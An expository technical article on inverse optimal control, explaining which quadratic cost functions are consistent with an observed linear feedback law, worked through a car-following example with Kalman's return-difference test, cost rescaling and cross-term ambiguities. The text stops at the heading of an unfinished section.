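# Inferring the cost function behind an autonomous controller: what behaviour can and cannot reveal

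## Cost functions, feedback laws and the inverse question

In optimal control, a branch of engineering mathematics, the designer of a controller first writes down a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible course of events. The designer then calculates the rule for acting that keeps this number as low as possible. The theory took its modern form around 1960 in the work of the engineer Rudolf Kalman. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, recount how quickly practitioners adopted it, including those on the Apollo lunar programme.

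Inverse optimal control uses a controller's observed behaviour to infer which cost function it minimises. This matters to auditors of automated vehicles, who want to know how a car trades safety against progress and comfort. They can watch the car drive but often cannot read its software. If two cost functions with different trade-offs produce the same driving, an auditor cannot tell from that driving which one the car uses.

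### State, control and cost

The state of a system, written x, is a list of numbers that sums up everything about the present that matters for the future. Anyone who knows the state now and all the inputs to come can work out what the system will do. In a mechanical system the state usually consists of positions and velocities. The control, written u, is the input that the controller chooses. In a linear system both act in proportion:

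x' = Ax + Bu

The prime means rate of change. The matrix A describes how the state changes without control, and B describes how the control affects that change. Real machines are only approximately linear, and only over a limited range, but theorists can answer the inverse question most completely for linear systems.

The standard cost for such a system adds up two penalties over time:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

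Here ᵀ marks a transpose, and the state is defined to be zero when everything is where it should be. The weighting matrix Q sets the penalty on deviations of the state from zero, and R sets the penalty on using the control. If Q is diagonal with entries q1 and q2, and a single control has weight r, the integrand is q1x1² + q2x2² + ru². Squaring means that doubling an error quadruples its penalty. It also means that equal errors in opposite directions get the same penalty. This is a restriction for a car, since being a metre too close to the vehicle ahead and being a metre too far back are not obviously equally bad.

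Kwakernaak and Sivan's textbook chapter *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* gives the usual reason for including the control input in the cost. A cost that counts only the state generally leads to inputs of unlimited size, because pushing harder always removes the error sooner. Adding a term that penalises the input forces a compromise. To choose the weights, the chapter recommends solving the problem for many values of the control weight, plotting the accumulated squared error against the accumulated squared input, and picking a point on the curve where the error is small enough and the inputs are tolerable. In one of its worked examples, a motor that must hold a set speed, the weights come from trial and error. A designer may therefore have chosen Q and R because they gave acceptable behaviour in tests, without ever deciding how much acceleration a metre of error is worth.

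### From weights to gain

A feedback law is a rule that gives the control u for each state x. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the best feedback law is linear, u = -Kx, where K is a fixed table of numbers called the gain matrix. This law is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

The route from (A, B, Q, R) to K goes through a third matrix, P. Suppose the system is in state x and the controller acts optimally from now on. The total cost still to be paid, the "cost-to-go", turns out to be xᵀPx. At each instant the best control minimises the cost being paid now plus the rate at which the cost-to-go is changing:

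xᵀQx + uᵀRu + 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = -R⁻¹BᵀPx, so K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Along an optimal path the sum above must equal zero, since whatever the controller pays now comes off what it still has to pay. Putting the optimal u back in gives an equation for P alone, the algebraic Riccati equation:

AᵀP + PA - PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

The equation above is for a task with no end date. When the task stops at a fixed time T, P changes as the deadline approaches, and so does the gain. *From the Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR) to the (Deterministic) Kalman Filter* (Bamieh, 2026) sets out this case, in which the left-hand side of the equation equals -P' instead of zero and one solves backwards from the penalty the designer puts on the final state.

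Kalman's 1960 work established when the version with no deadline is well defined. As Bernhard and Deschamps present it, the system must be controllable, meaning that from any state, some input can bring the system to zero. The finite-horizon P then settles to a constant as the deadline moves further away. If every possible motion of the state also affects the cost (observability), P is positive definite, so any nonzero state has a positive cost-to-go, and the resulting law drives every error to zero.

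### A car following another vehicle

Take a car behind another vehicle that travels at constant speed. Let x1 be the gap error in metres, counted as positive when the car is too close, and let x2 be its rate of change. The control u is the car's acceleration. Then

x1' = x2, x2' = u

In matrix form, A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is the column with entries 0 and 1. Suppose the designer chose Q = diag(1, 2) and R = 1, so that the car minimises the integral of x1² + 2x2² + u². Write P with rows (p1, p2) and (p2, p3). The Riccati equation splits into three ordinary ones:

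- 1 - p2² = 0
- p1 - p2p3 = 0
- 2 + 2p2 - p3² = 0

The first gives p2 = 1, the third then gives p3 = 2, and the second gives p1 = 2. (The other roots solve the algebra too, but with them P is not positive definite.) Since K = R⁻¹BᵀP is just the second row of P, the gain is (1, 2) and the feedback law is

u = -x1 - 2x2

A car that starts one metre too close, with no relative speed, brakes at 1 m/s². It eases off over the first second, then accelerates gently to match the vehicle ahead, and the gap error shrinks as (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ without changing sign. The total cost of the manoeuvre is 2, the upper-left entry of P. The gap error contributes 1.25, the relative speed 0.5 and the acceleration 0.25.

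The upper-left entry of P, p1, determines the cost of the manoeuvre but does not appear in the feedback law. The gain depends only on the part of P that B selects, so some information about the cost is lost in going from cost to behaviour.

With general diagonal weights the same three equations give

k1 = √(q1/r), k2 = √(2k1 + q2/r)

where k1 and k2 are the two entries of K. A few cases show how the weights shape the driving:

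| Q | R | Feedback law | How the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 2) | 1 | u = -x1 - 2x2 | smoothly, no overshoot |
| diag(1, 7) | 1 | u = -x1 - 3x2 | more slowly, no overshoot |
| diag(16, 1) | 1 | u = -4x1 - 3x2 | faster, slight overshoot |
| diag(10, 20) | 10 | u = -x1 - 2x2 | exactly as in the first row |

### Kalman's question

In a short RAND memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy as given, asked which criterion functions lead to it, and solved some simple cases. Later work cites Kalman's statement of the inverse problem of optimal control theory in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), which is to start from a known feedback law and "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". "Performance index" is an older term for a cost function.

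The word "all" makes the answer a set of costs, and Kalman did not assume that the set has exactly one member, or any. His complete analysis covered constant linear dynamics, a constant linear law, a state that can be measured, a quadratic cost with constant coefficients and a single control. The car example meets all five conditions, so his analysis applies to it.

### Only ratios are at stake

The last row of the table shows the simplest way for two cost functions to produce the same feedback law. Multiplying the whole cost function by a positive number c multiplies the cost of every possible course of action by c, so the same one still has the lowest cost. Replacing Q and R with cQ and cR changes P to cP, and c cancels in the gain: (cR)⁻¹Bᵀ(cP) = R⁻¹BᵀP = K. With Q = diag(10, 20) and R = 10, the manoeuvre above has a cost of 20 instead of 2, but the car moves in exactly the same way.

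The formulas for k1 and k2 contain only the ratios q1/r and q2/r, so observing behaviour can reveal at most these ratios, not the absolute weight a controller places on the gap. The ratios also depend on the units used. In diag(1, 2), the 1 weights a squared distance and the 2 weights a squared speed, so the matrix does not mean that matching speed matters twice as much as keeping distance. Measuring time in minutes would change the numbers without changing how the car drives.

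Researchers usually remove the scale by convention. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, require the diagonal entries of R to sum to one. Others set R equal to the identity matrix. With a single control, this is the same harmless choice of unit. With several controls, it also assumes that the analyst already knows how the controller weighs them against each other, for example steering against braking. Fixing the scale does not remove the other ambiguities. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) treats positive scaling as intrinsic to the problem and separates it from a further ambiguity that arises when a system has fewer controls than state variables. The car, with one control and two state variables, is such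 a system, and a whole family of cost functions with off-diagonal entries in Q produces the same feedback law.

### Existence, uniqueness and estimation

When people ask whether we can infer the cost, they often combine at least three questions, and a yes to one is little evidence about the answers to the others.

Some control laws that work well enough are not optimal for any quadratic cost of the kind above. The law u = -x1 - x2 closes the gap, but its k2 is 1, and the formula for k2 gives a value of at least √(2k1), which here is about 1.41. Allowing off-diagonal entries in Q does not change this. Kalman's paper contains a general test for whether such a cost exists, based on how the feedback loop responds at each frequency. For tasks of fixed length, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem (2018)* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a time-varying gain to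 be optimal for some quadratic cost.

Even if an observer knew the feedback law exactly and R were fixed, more than one cost would generally remain possible, as Zhang and Ringh (2023) show in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*. Their example is a discrete-time system closely related to the car, in which the control changes a speed that in turn changes a position. One cost penalizes only the squared position. Another adds the squared speed, with weight α, and a matching term in speed times position. For small positive α, the two costs yield the same gain. An observer who concluded that the controller does not penalize speed could therefore be wrong, and no further data from the same system would expose the mistake.

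Even if the cost function is unique in theory, real observations are finite and noisy and may yield a poor estimate of it. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) clearly separates these issues for tasks of fixed length, with R set to the identity and no penalty on the final state. It first proves that the full sequence of gains determines Q if the task is long enough. It then shows that whether a set of exact trajectories determines Q depends on how varied they are. Finally, it adds noise and proves that its estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true Q as data accumulate. Many popular methods instead look for the cost that least violates the mathematical conditions for optimality, and Zhang and Ringh cite a proof that such methods are not consistent under noise.

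Uniqueness is defined relative to fixed dynamics, a class of cost functions and a set of observations. A cost in the class is consistent if it makes the observed behaviour optimal. A quantity is identifiable if every consistent cost gives it the same value, and the cost as a whole is identifiable if only one consistent cost remains once the scale is fixed. Jin and colleagues use this last definition, calling a cost identifiable when no other cost in the class reproduces the observed actions.

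By this definition, identifiability depends on the class, so an analyst can always get a unique answer by ruling out enough alternatives in advance. That answer is only as sound as the reasons for ruling them out. The definition also applies to each quantity separately. For the car, q1 is not identifiable because rescaling changes it, but q1/r is identifiable because k1 = 1 implies q1/r = 1.

### Recovering the cost, recovering the law, predicting behaviour

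An observer may want only the feedback law, which means finding the gain K. This can succeed where recovering the cost fails. The gain from Zhang and Ringh's estimator converges to the true gain, even though the cost it returns may differ from the true one. Knowing the gain is enough to predict what the controller will do in any state under the same conditions.

Knowing the feedback law is no longer enough when conditions change. Suppose a heavy load halves the acceleration the car gets from a given command, and the designer recomputes the law for the same cost, Q = diag(1, 2) and R = 1. The Riccati equation now gives u = -x1 - 2.45x2. Someone who knew the cost could derive this new law, which cannot be derived from the old law alone.

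Jin and colleagues ran a small numerical test of this difference. Their system has the same structure as the car, in time steps of 0.2. Their controller uses receding-horizon control, which means it plans several steps ahead, applies only the first action and then plans again. They recorded eight actions from a controller that planned ten steps ahead, then predicted its first action at 1,000 new states after shortening the plan to four steps or two. A law fitted directly to the recorded actions had a mean error of 0.70 with four steps and 1.86 with two. Inferring a cost and re-solving the planning problem reduced these errors to 0.16 and 0.38. Adding 5 per cent noise to the recorded actions barely changed either result.

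The inferred Q differed from the true one, which could not be determined from the gain because Q has three unknown entries here and the gain provides only two numbers. The wrong cost still predicted far better than a correctly fitted law. Its errors were not zero, though, and the test changed only the length of the plan, so it provides little evidence of how well such a cost would predict if the dynamics changed.

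## Which feedback laws are optimal for some quadratic cost

The formula for k2 ruled out the law u = -x1 - x2 for the following car. Kalman's test works for any linear system with one control, and it uses only the dynamics and the gain, so nobody has to search through possible weights.

### Kalman's test

Cut the feedback loop where the command enters the system, and inject a command that oscillates at frequency ω. The state oscillates in response, and the gain turns that oscillation into a new command. The injected signal minus the returning one, per unit of injected signal, is the return difference:

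1 + K(iωI - A)⁻¹B

Here i is the square root of -1, I is the identity matrix, and the term after the 1 is the loop gain. A law is stable if it drives every error to zero. It is optimal if it minimises some cost with a positive R and a Q that gives no state a negative penalty (a positive semidefinite Q). By Kalman's Theorem 6, a stable law is optimal if and only if its return difference has magnitude at least one at every frequency.

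Engineers cared about the return difference long before optimal control. When the system differs slightly from its model, feedback divides the resulting error by the return difference. Feedback therefore reduces the error if the return difference has a magnitude above one and enlarges it if the magnitude is below one. Anderson and Moore (1971), in *Linear Optimal Control*, derive further consequences for systems with a single control. An optimal loop stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if something in the loop adds a phase lag of less than 60 degrees.

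Kalman assumes that the dynamics and the feedback law are linear and constant, so the frequency response describes the loop completely. He also assumes that the controller measures the whole state. A car that measures only its gap and estimates its relative speed has an estimator inside the loop, and the theorem as stated does not apply to that combination. Finally, he assumes a single control, which makes the return difference an ordinary complex number and lets the unknown R drop out of the test.

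### Where the inequality comes from

The "only if" half follows from the Riccati equation in a few lines. Since K = R⁻¹BᵀP, the term PBR⁻¹BᵀP equals KᵀRK. Adding and subtracting sP, for any complex number s, gives

P(sI - A) + (-sI - Aᵀ)P + KᵀRK = Q

Now multiply on the left by Bᵀ(-sI - Aᵀ)⁻¹ and on the right by (sI - A)⁻¹B. Every remaining P stands next to a B, so the relation BᵀP = RK replaces it with K. With one control, R is a number r. Divide by r and add 1 to both sides, and the left side factors into the return difference at s times the return difference at -s. Setting s = iω makes these two factors complex conjugates, which leaves

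|1 + K(iωI - A)⁻¹B|² = 1 + g\*Qg/r, where g = (iωI - A)⁻¹B

The vector g is the state's response to a unit oscillation in the control, and g\* is its conjugate transpose. If Q gives no state a negative penalty, g\*Qg cannot be negative, so the return difference cannot fall below one.

For the car, g has the entries -1/ω² and -i/ω. The left side of the identity becomes

1 + (k2² - 2k1)/ω² + k1²/ω⁴

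and the right side becomes 1 + (q2/r)/ω² + (q1/r)/ω⁴. With gains (1, 2) the squared return difference is 1 + 2/ω² + 1/ω⁴, which exceeds one at every frequency. With gains (1, 1) it is 1 - 1/ω² + 1/ω⁴. This drops below one as soon as ω exceeds 1 radian per second, and reaches its lowest value, 0.75, at about 1.4. Matching the coefficients shows what would be needed to produce these gains: q2 = -r, a cost that rewards the car for relative speed. An off-diagonal entry in Q cannot help, because it cancels out of g\*Qg.

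An observer could recognise the boundary between the two cases, k2² = 2k1, by how far the car overshoots. If the car starts too close, with no relative speed, then on the boundary it overshoots the correct gap by 4.3 per cent of the initial error, whatever the value of k1. With gains (1, 1) it overshoots by 16 per cent. Any linear law that corrects the error without oscillating passes the test. Under such a law the error is normally a sum of two decaying exponentials, with rates a and b, so k2² - 2k1 equals a² + b², which is positive.

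A controller that fails the test can still be a good one. The law with gains (1, 1) fails but stays stable when commands reach the wheels up to about 0.71 seconds late, compared with about 0.65 seconds for the law with gains (1, 2), which passes.

### From the inequality back to a cost

Anderson and Moore prove the "if" half by constructing a cost. Let ψ(s) = det(sI - A) and φ(s) = det(sI - A + BK) be the characteristic polynomials of the system without and with feedback, so that the return difference is φ/ψ. If its magnitude never falls below one, then |φ(iω)|² - |ψ(iω)|² is never negative, so it equals |m(iω)|² for some polynomial m. In suitable coordinates the coefficients of m form a vector d, and the cost has Q = ddᵀ and R = 1. By the identity, the optimal law for this cost has the same return-difference magnitude as the original law. Both laws are stable, so they have the same φ and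 therefore the same gain.

For the car with gains (1, 2), φ(s) = s² + 2s + 1 and ψ(s) = s². The difference of their squared magnitudes at s = iω is 1 + 2ω², which equals |1 + √2iω|², so the construction gives the cost (x1 + √2x2)² + u². The law is optimal for this cost, but the designer in the example minimised a different one, x1² + 2x2² + u².

The theorem requires the law to be stable because the return-difference magnitude alone does not rule out unstable laws. For example, u = -x1 + 2x2 has the same return-difference magnitude as u = -x1 - 2x2 at every frequency, but it makes the gap error grow without limit. The same problem can arise when fitting weights to an observed gain. For discrete-time systems, *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) warns that the fitting procedure may find a valid cost for a gain that does not stabilise the system. Solving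 the forward problem with the fitted weights exposes the error, because the optimal law for that cost does stabilise the system and so cannot be the observed one.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that anyone designed the controller by minimising a cost. An engineer could have chosen gains (1, 2) to make both decay rates equal 1 per second, without writing down any weights. Anderson and Moore consider designers who choose decay rates this way. If the chosen set of rates fails the test and contains a real rate, making that rate fast enough always produces a set that passes.

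### Several controls

With m controls, the return difference is an m-by-m matrix, T = I + K(iωI - A)⁻¹B, and the inequality becomes the condition that T\*RT - R has no negative eigenvalue at any frequency. R no longer cancels, so the analyst has to find a single positive definite R that works at every frequency. Anderson proved in 1966 that if such an R exists, a stable law is optimal for some positive semidefinite Q, given controllability and a further technical condition.

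At very high frequencies, the largest part of T\*RT - R is (RKB - (RKB)ᵀ)/(iω), which has eigenvalues of both signs unless it is zero. RKB must therefore be symmetric, which already rules out many laws. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, credits this condition to Suga, who worked with the Riccati equation instead of frequencies. With one control, RKB is a single number, so the condition holds automatically and Kalman never had to state it.

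Jameson and Kreindler's *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973) gives conditions that can be checked without knowing R. In their notation the law is u = Dx, so D = -K. A positive definite R and a symmetric P that fit the law exist if and only if DB has m independent real eigenvectors and BD has the same rank as D. The rank condition always holds when no control duplicates the effect of others. These conditions don't restrict the sign of Q, so a law that meets them may be optimal only for a cost with negative penalties.

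An example shows what the eigenvector condition excludes. Let a point move in the plane, with its two velocities as the controls: x1' = u1 and x2' = u2. The law u1 = -x1 - x2, u2 = x1 - x2 brings the point to the origin along a spiral. Here B is the identity and DB has the complex eigenvalues -1 ± i, so this law is not optimal for any cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu with a positive definite R, whatever the signs in Q. The optimal velocity for such a cost is -R⁻¹Px, which cannot produce a spiral because R⁻¹P has only real eigenvalues.

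For the standard problem, Fujii and Narazaki's *A complete solution to the inverse problem of optimal control* (1982) completely characterises the optimal laws by combining the return-difference condition with a new geometric condition. Their follow-up, *A complete optimally condition in the inverse problem of optimal control* (1984), presents the geometric condition as an essential difference between problems with one control and problems with several.

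Later work often replaces the frequency test with a computation. *Hierarchical Decentralized Robust Optimal Design for Homogeneous Linear Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) treats the inverses of P and R as the unknowns. This makes the requirements linear, so a standard solver can search for matrices that satisfy them. For tasks of fixed length, where the gain K(t) changes over time, *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) starts with conditions for a constant R and a time-varying P(t) to fit the gain at every moment. It recovers R first, then Q and the penalty on the final state.

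### Changing the class of costs

Everything so far depends on which costs count. Suppose Q may contain negative penalties. With one control and r = 1, it is always possible to choose a symmetric P with BᵀP = K and then read Q off the Riccati equation. Every stable law then becomes optimal for something, as long as one compares it only with other ways of bringing the state to zero. (An unstable law is optimal in the same sense over a fixed period, with xᵀPx as the penalty on the final state.)

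The law with gains (1, 1), for example, minimises the integral of x1² - x2² + u². If a car starts one metre too close with no relative speed, the gap error adds 1 to this cost, the acceleration adds 0.5, and the relative speed subtracts 0.5.

One might reject that cost on the grounds that no sensible designer pays a car for relative speed. But a cross term between state and control gives the same law without any negative cost. Take

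(u + x1 + x2)²

This cost is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = -x1 - x2. It differs from the previous cost by the rate of change of (x1 + x2)², whose integral depends only on where the manoeuvre starts and ends. The two costs therefore rank manoeuvres that end at zero error in the same order. For any number of controls, every linear law u = -Kx, including the spiral, minimises (u + Kx)ᵀ(u + Kx). In discrete time, *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* proves that every stabilising gain is optimal for some positive definite cost per step, so once cross terms are available, allowing negative costs makes no additional stabilising gains optimal.

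A cost like (u + x1 + x2)² only restates the control rule, because it penalises departures from what the controller already does. An observer learns nothing from it about how the car trades off gap against comfort. But banning all cross terms is hard to justify, because some have a physical meaning. If u is engine thrust and drag slows the car in proportion to x2, the passengers feel an acceleration of u - cx2 for some constant c. Penalising the square of that acceleration puts the cross term -2cx2u into the cost.

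Letting the weights change over time also widens the class. Yokoyama reports an example by Suga that uses the same dynamics as the car. The gains (1, √3) are optimal for both x1² + x2² + u² and x2² - 2tx1x2 + u², where t is time. The second cost has no separate penalty on the gap error and can be negative. Yokoyama considers such examples unrealistic because designers usually choose penalties that are never negative.

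Allowing higher powers in the cost makes only a limited difference. Yokoyama showed that if the penalty on the state may be any non-negative polynomial but the penalty on the control stays quadratic, a linear law on a controllable linear system can still be optimal only for a quadratic cost. Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems*, also raised the power of the control, combining u to the power 2r with a polynomial in the state, which admits new laws. For the car, the quadratic case requires k2² ≥ 2k1, and the necessary condition for general r is k2² ≥ 2rk1/(2r - 1). The law u = -x1 - 1.3x2 fails Kalman's test but minimises a cost of degree four. The law u = -x1 - x2 fails for every r, because the bound approaches 1 as r grows but always exceeds it.

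The statement that a controller "minimises a cost" is meaningful only once the class of costs is specified. If cross terms are allowed, every linear law minimises some cost. If the weights must be constant, with no cross terms or negative penalties, the statement can be false, though for the car this excludes only laws that oscillate too much. If a law minimises no cost in the chosen class, that is evidence against the class or the assumed dynamics, but the controller may still have an objective.

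### Nonlinear systems

The basic approach carries over to nonlinear systems, with a general cost-to-go V(x) in place of xᵀPx. Yokoyama reviews Thau (1967), who showed how to calculate the state penalty L from a control law and a matching V, for systems x' = F(x) + Bu and costs L(x) + R(u). Yokoyama objected that Thau did not discuss whether the resulting L is non-negative, since a negative L opens the same loophole as a negative Q. Yokoyama and Kinnen (1972), in *The inverse problem of the optimal regulator*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions on the cost for a general class of systems with several controls.

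Moylan and Anderson (1973) found a counterpart to Kalman's inequality for systems in which the control enters linearly. They considered a law u = -k(x) and a cost m(x) + uᵀu, with m never negative. If the law is optimal, then for any input u applied to the system starting at zero, the integral of |u + k(x)|² is at least the integral of |u|². The converse holds under technical conditions. In the linear case, passing u through the return difference gives u + Kx, so the inequality is Kalman's condition stated in terms of total energy over time instead of magnitude at each frequency.

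In one dimension the inequality excludes very little. If x' = u, any smooth law u = -k(x) that always pushes x towards zero minimises k(x)² + u². For example, the law u = -x³ minimises x⁶ + u².

In *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, Casti (1974) derived a partial differential equation that every cost consistent with a given nonlinear law must satisfy. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) added conditions under which two costs produce the same law. The 1974 equation assumes no particular form for the cost, so Casti thought it had limited practical value. To get usable answers, the analyst first has to choose a form, such as a quadratic or a finite power series, and then solve for the coefficients.

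## All the quadratic costs behind one feedback law

Suppose the dynamics are linear and the cost has the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with constant weights and no cross terms between state and control. An observer who knows A, B and K exactly can then write down every such cost that produces the law. Jameson and Kreindler showed how in 1973 by taking the formulas that give the gain from the weights and solving them in reverse, first for R, then P, then Q.

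### From the gain back to the weights

The gain formula K = R⁻¹BᵀP rearranges to BᵀP = RK, and RKB again has to be symmetric. Let the columns of V be the eigenvectors of BᵀKᵀ. Provided the law passes the existence tests, every suitable R has the form

R = VGVᵀ

where G is positive definite and commutes with the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues all differ, G must be diagonal, and its m positive entries are free. If some eigenvalues coincide, G may have off-diagonal entries as well.

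Once the observer has picked an R, BᵀP = RK is a set of linear equations for P. One solution is KᵀR(KB)⁻¹K. The others come from adding any symmetric matrix Y with BᵀY = 0, which leaves BᵀP unchanged. The Riccati equation then gives Q:

Q = KᵀRK - AᵀP - PA

The observer keeps the choices for which Q is positive semidefinite and need not check P separately. Because the law drives every error to zero, xᵀPx is the total cost of doing so, which cannot be negative if the penalties are nonnegative.

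The resulting set of costs is convex, because a manoeuvre that minimises two costs also minimises any weighted average of them. Between any two consistent costs there is therefore a continuum of others.

### A free cross term in car following

In the following-car example, the gains are (1, 2) and R = 1. Since B has the entries 0 and 1, the condition BᵀY = 0 leaves Y with a single free entry, in the upper left. Changing it changes p1, which does not appear in the feedback law. The formula for Q gives the rows (1, c) and (c, 2), where c = 2 - p1. Q is positive semidefinite as long as c² is at most 2, so c can be anything between about -1.41 and 1.41.

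| c | Integrand of the cost | Total for a car that starts one metre too close |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | (x1 - x2)² + x2² + u² | 3 |
| 0 | x1² + 2x2² + u² | 2 |
| 1 | (x1 + x2)² + x2² + u² | 1 |

All three costs give u = -x1 - 2x2. The designer in the example chose the cost in the middle row. In the last row, x1 + x2 is the gap error the car will have in one second if its relative speed stays the same, so this looks like the cost of a designer who wanted the car to anticipate. In the first row, x1 - x2 is the gap error the car had one second ago if its relative speed has stayed the same, which would be an odd thing to penalise.

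They agree because x1' = x2, which makes 2cx1x2 the rate of change of cx1². Over any manoeuvre that ends at the correct gap, this term integrates to -c times the square of the initial gap error, however the car drives. A term whose integral depends only on the endpoints is called a total-derivative term.

The same is true of every Y in Jameson and Kreindler's construction. For any symmetric Y, xᵀYx changes at the rate 2xᵀY(Ax + Bu). If BᵀY = 0, the control drops out, leaving xᵀ(AᵀY + YA)x, which can be included in an ordinary state penalty. Casti (1976), in *Invariant Theory, the Riccati Group, and Linear Control Problems*, described this freedom as one of four kinds of transformation of a control problem whose effect on the solution is easy to calculate. Adding a constant symmetric matrix M to P changes Q to Q - AᵀM - MA and adds -MB to the cross term between state and control. The cross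 term stays at zero only if MB = 0, which limits the rank of M to at most n - m. The corresponding device in reinforcement learning, with discounting, is potential shaping.

The cancellation depends on the manoeuvre ending at zero error. If the car's task stopped after ten seconds with no penalty on the final state, the term would leave c times the square of the final gap error. The car can influence that error, so c would affect how it drives. Zhang and Ringh likewise contrast the ambiguity they find for tasks without an end with earlier uniqueness results for tasks of fixed length.

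Changing the dynamics does not always distinguish equivalent costs. The heavy load in the earlier example halved the effect of each command but left x1' = x2 unchanged, so every value of c leads to the same new law, u = -x1 - 2.45x2. In general, though, the change in Q depends on A, so two costs that give the same law under one A may give different laws under another.

### When the weight on relative speed is free

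In the table above, the weights on x1² and x2² stay at 1 and 2 when the cost is multiplied out, and only the cross term varies. With a third state, the weights on the squared terms can vary too. This matters because an auditor cares more about the weight on relative speed than about a cross term.

Suppose the car controls its jerk, the rate of change of its acceleration, so that x1' = x2, x2' = x3 and x3' = u. The cost x1² + 3x2² + 3x3² + u² leads to the gains (1, 3, 3), which make every error decay at a rate of 1 per second. The product x1x2 changes at the rate x2² + x1x3. Over a manoeuvre that ends at zero, a penalty on x2² is therefore worth the same, up to a constant, as a penalty on -x1x3. Moving the entire weight from one to the other gives

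x1² - 3x1x3 + 3x3² + u²

This cost is never negative, does not penalize relative speed, and produces exactly the same driving. Adjusting the x1x3 term allows x2² to have any weight from 0 to about 6.46 without changing the gains or introducing a negative penalty.

Kreindler and Hedrick's early paper *On the Equivalence of Quadratic Loss Functions* (1970) counted the parameters that remain once transformations of this kind have removed everything redundant. As Casti reports the result, a problem with a single control needs exactly n parameters, and the diagonal entries of Q can serve as those parameters. For the jerk-controlled car, moving all cross terms onto the diagonal turns every cost behind the gains (1, 3, 3) into Q = diag(1, 3, 3) with R = 1.

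A diagonal Q is thus a convenient standard form, but it isn't evidence about what the designer wrote. It can even mislead about signs. The cost x1² + 2x1x3 + 3x3² + u² is never negative and has no relative-speed term, but its diagonal form gives relative speed a weight of -2. An auditor who assumed a diagonal Q would wrongly conclude that the car gets a reward for relative speed.

### Completing the square

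The Riccati equation and the relation BᵀP = RK together give an identity that holds for any control, optimal or not:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (xᵀPx)' = (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx)

To check it, expand the rate of change of xᵀPx as xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x + 2xᵀPBu, replace PB with KᵀR, and use the Riccati equation to turn Q + AᵀP + PA into KᵀRK. Integrating over a manoeuvre that starts at x0 and ends at zero gives

J = x0ᵀPx0 + ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

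The controller can't change the first term. The second term penalizes any input other than u = -Kx, so the controller makes it zero by choosing that input.

Q and P do not appear in that penalty. Suppose the car is one metre too close at matched speed and waits a second before it reacts. During that second u + Kx equals 1, so waiting adds 1 to the cost, whatever the value of c. With a single control, R is a number that sets the scale, and K alone determines the ranking of all manoeuvres that start from a given state and end at zero, including those the controller would never carry out. For one control, then, the ambiguity in Q matters less in practice than the long list of consistent costs suggests.

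The value of c matters when comparing different starting points. The remaining cost is 2 - c for a car that is one metre too close at matched speed, and 2 for a car at the right gap but closing at 1 m/s, so which is worse depends on the sign of c. A car that only follows the vehicle ahead never has to make this comparison, but a car that used these costs to choose between two gaps to merge into would, and its choices would reveal something about c.

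With several controls, R is a matrix. Two consistent costs with different R both assign zero penalty to u = -Kx, but they can rank two departures from it differently.

### Counting the free dimensions

A symmetric Q has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries and R has m(m + 1)/2, while the gain matrix provides mn numbers. If the eigenvalues of KB are distinct, R keeps m free parameters. The matrix Y acts only on the n - m directions that B does not reach, so it has (n - m)(n - m + 1)/2. The set of consistent costs therefore has

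m + (n - m)(n - m + 1)/2

dimensions, one of which is the overall scale. This equals the number of weights minus the number of gains.

| States | Controls | Weights in Q and R | Gains | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

A system with four states and two controls, roughly the size of a simple model of a car that steers and brakes, has 13 cost weights but only 8 feedback gains, so 5 dimensions of the cost stay free. One is the scale, one is the relative weight of the two control directions, and three are total-derivative terms. If the number of controls stays fixed, the number of gains grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of weights grows with the square of the number of states, so a more detailed model leaves more of the cost undetermined.

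Requiring that Q have no negative penalties usually limits how far Q can move in each free direction, but at the edge it can rule out a direction entirely. If the car's cost is x1² + u², with no weight on relative speed, any Q that gives the same law has rows (1, c) and (c, 0), and any nonzero c would create a negative penalty. The law with gains (1, 1.41) therefore has only one consistent cost, apart from the scale. In 1974 Casti stated that, with R set to the identity, K determines Q only if there are as many controls as states and B is invertible. This is correct if negative penalties are allowed, but the car is a counterexample if they are excluded.

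Jin and colleagues used this counting argument to derive a limit for receding-horizon controllers. If the cost has no linear terms, nobody can uniquely recover more than mn unknown parameters after fixing the scale, however many actions they record. This is because all the recorded actions come from one linear law with only mn entries, and any continuous map from more than mn parameters to those entries must produce the same law for some different parameter values. Linear terms in the cost, which can make the controller aim for a nonzero target, add a constant offset to the law and raise the limit to m(n + 1).

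Staying below the limit does not guarantee a unique answer, as a very simple system with two controls demonstrates.

### Two channels with no exchange rate

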